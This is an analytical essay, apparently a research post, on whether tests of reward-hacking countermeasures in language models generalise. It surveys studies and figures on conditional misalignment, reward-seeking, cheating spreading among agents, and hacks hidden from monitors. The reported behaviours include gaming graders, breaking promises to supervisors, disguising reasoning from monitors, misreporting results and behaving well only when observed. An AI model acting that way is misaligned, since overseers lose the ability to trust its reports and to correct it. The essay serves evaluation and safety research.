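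Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or where no misbehaviour would score well. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. The researchers say it is very hard to tell from ordinary alignment evaluations that anything is wrong with the model.

A held-out exploit test would probably catch Hacker-Opus, since such a test has both a grader and an exploit that scores well. But the effect of a countermeasure could depend just as much on context. A model might avoid every exploit in short coding problems and still hack during a long task in an unfamiliar codebase. Rogero describes earlier work at Anthropic that suggests this. Reward hacking had led to misbehaviour, which training on human feedback removed in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

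Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a standard test can easily miss such behaviour. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

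They then tested three common remedies, using cues that resembled the bad training data.

- Mixing in harmless data. With 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o misbehaved in less than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions. With an instruction to format the answer like code, the rate was 22.3%.
- Training on harmless data afterwards. This worked much better. After 10,000 harmless examples, the rate with the coding cue was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.
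- Inoculation prompting. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. When they restored the prompt at test time, 21.6% of answers to other questions were misaligned if the training answers came from a different model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself.

Developers who use inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning train a model on its own attempts, usually with its reasoning included. Both features seem to help. With DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers written with reasoning cut the last of these rates from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that drop remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning before training, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of it. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning and did not study reward hacking, so their rates are weak evidence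 of how often a countermeasure against hacking would fail in this way.

A test suite that runs each model alone would miss cheating that agents pick up from teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the record marked the teammate's cheat as accepted. Most copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

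A team can partly answer this objection by running each held-out exploit in several contexts. It knows its own training data, so it can choose cues that outsiders would struggle to guess. After inoculation prompting, for example, it could test with the original prompt, a paraphrase and a prompt that forbids hacking. The prompt that forbids hacking might still trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained one model to take on an unwanted persona when prompted to adopt an unexpected character, and the persona also returned when the prompt told the model never to adopt one. The team could still leave out a context that triggers hacking, just as it could leave out an exploit.

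### Is it restraint, or an expectation of being caught?

A model may also leave an unfamiliar exploit alone because it expects the grader to punish cheating. In a test with a grader, it would behave the same way as a model that is disposed to do the task as intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their method, developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changes those beliefs and measures how the behaviour responds:

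1. The researchers generate thousands of memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader may reward single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

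The swap matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. It would then follow the grader in order to please the users. The score is the gap

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other authority doesn't. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

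They applied this to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On choices of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The same pattern appeared in tasks involving honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the job only by using it.

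| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint.

Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one choice of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that hacked shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models had apparently learned something broader than one exploit.

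A model can pass a held-out test because it expects cheating to be punished. Suppose a countermeasure penalises 13 exploit types and the test uses 13 others. If a reward-seeking model concludes that the grader punishes cheating in general, it will avoid the held-out types too, and the countermeasure will seem to have generalised very well. But the model may hack again wherever it believes nobody checks. Training on more exploit types would not necessarily help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader punishes won't hack during training, so there will be no hacking to penalise.

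Baum and colleagues argue that ordinary training rewards this kind of conditional behaviour. In an invented example, a successful hack gains one point and a flagged one loses five. If the monitor flags every hack during alignment training, each hack there loses five points. If it flags only 5% during task training, a hack there gains 0.7 points on average. The highest-scoring model therefore follows the rule in the first setting and breaks it in the second, as long as it can tell the two apart. For such a model, a safety rule is an obstacle to get around rather than evidence of what the developers intend. The argument shows which policy the incentives favour, but not how often models learn it.

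There is some evidence that a recent model changes its behaviour when it knows about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment with a planted shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task whose flaw nobody had planted. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as an instruction to behave well.

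The o3 result comes from a single training run and may not be typical. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo may not be reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

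Their method also suggests the best reply to this objection. A team could fine-tune two copies of the treated model, one on documents saying that the grader punishes hacking and the other on documents saying that only a passing score counts. If both copies rarely use the held-out exploits, their restraint probably doesn't depend on expecting punishment. The documents would have to describe only the grader, because the Anthropic experiment showed that descriptions of how models behave can themselves change how much models hack. The approach may also stop working as models get better at recognising implanted beliefs.

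### Undetected hacks count as successes

Evaluations count undetected cheating as honest work, so measured hack rates are lower bounds as long as false alarms are rare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own cheating figures as lower bounds because the model it uses to review attempts may miss some cases.

The number of missed hacks can be large. Rogero cites a review in which Cursor, a coding tool company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. An auditor model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A plain pass rate would have counted all of these as successes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found both leaked answers and gamed graders when it searched its own evaluation logs.

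If missed hacks lowered every rate by the same proportion, they would do little harm to a comparison of two models. The bigger problem is that a countermeasure can change how detectable the hacks are. With few false alarms, the measured rate is roughly

$$H_{\text{measured}} \approx d \times H_{\text{true}}$$

where $d$ is the share of hacks that the evaluators detect. Suppose that a model hacks in 30% of attempts both before and after a countermeasure, but afterwards its reasoning no longer gives the hacks away. If $d$ falls from 82% to 44%, as it did on *Terminal Wrench* when the detector could not see the agent's reasoning, the measured rate falls from about 25% to 13%. The countermeasure seems to have nearly halved hacking when it has only hidden it.

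This worry is realistic because, as Rogero notes, training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can lead the model to disguise that reasoning while it keeps hacking. Human readers can be fooled too. peralice skimmed some attempts that a grader had flagged and at first suspected bugs in the grader, but then looked more closely and found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

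Evaluators can estimate $d$ by running their detector on known hacks, as UK AISI did with examples found by hand. They should do this separately for the treated and untreated models. The estimate will still tend to be too high, because hacks that people can find are probably easier to detect than the rest. Evaluators who plant exploits, as Roth and colleagues did, avoid this problem for those exploits.

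Another approach is to review every attempt. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models reviewed all 2,912 attempts by fourteen models, and people checked every finding included in the count. They found exploit attempts in 38 (1.3%). The human check removes false alarms but doesn't catch exploit attempts that the reviewing models missed. The benchmark also grades each solution with its own clean copy of the source and the checking code, so attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score. Missing a tampering attempt would make the count of hacks too low but wouldn't change the model's result on the task.

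### A suite contains only exploits that someone thought of

If a model never hacks on 13 held-out exploit types, and those types are a random sample of all the types it could meet, it might still hack on up to about 21% of all types. At 21%, there would be about a 5% chance that a sample of 13 included none of the types it hacks on, since $0.79^{13} \approx 0.05$. Real suites are less informative because they cannot include types that nobody has imagined. Anthropic's audits before its cybersecurity incidents had a gap of this sort, which the company filled only afterwards.

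Scenarios written by outsiders help because outsiders may think of situations the developer didn't. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
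| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) emphasises the low exploit rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. The high rates are also useful because they show that models can find the exploits. The two Google models differ by almost 55 points, so the developer alone is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

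The tracker can't show why the rates differ, because it compares released models and Gray Swan's figures don't include which exploits each one was trained against. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a general disposition against reward hacking, or from patches for exploits much like those in the scenarios. Recognising the test could also lower a model's rate, which is a particular concern for Fable 5.2. Now that the results are public, developers also have a reason to tune their models against these scenarios.

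Developers could make such comparisons more informative by telling Gray Swan, in confidence, which exploit types their training covered. The tracker could then show two rates for each model, one for scenarios with those exploit types and one for the rest.
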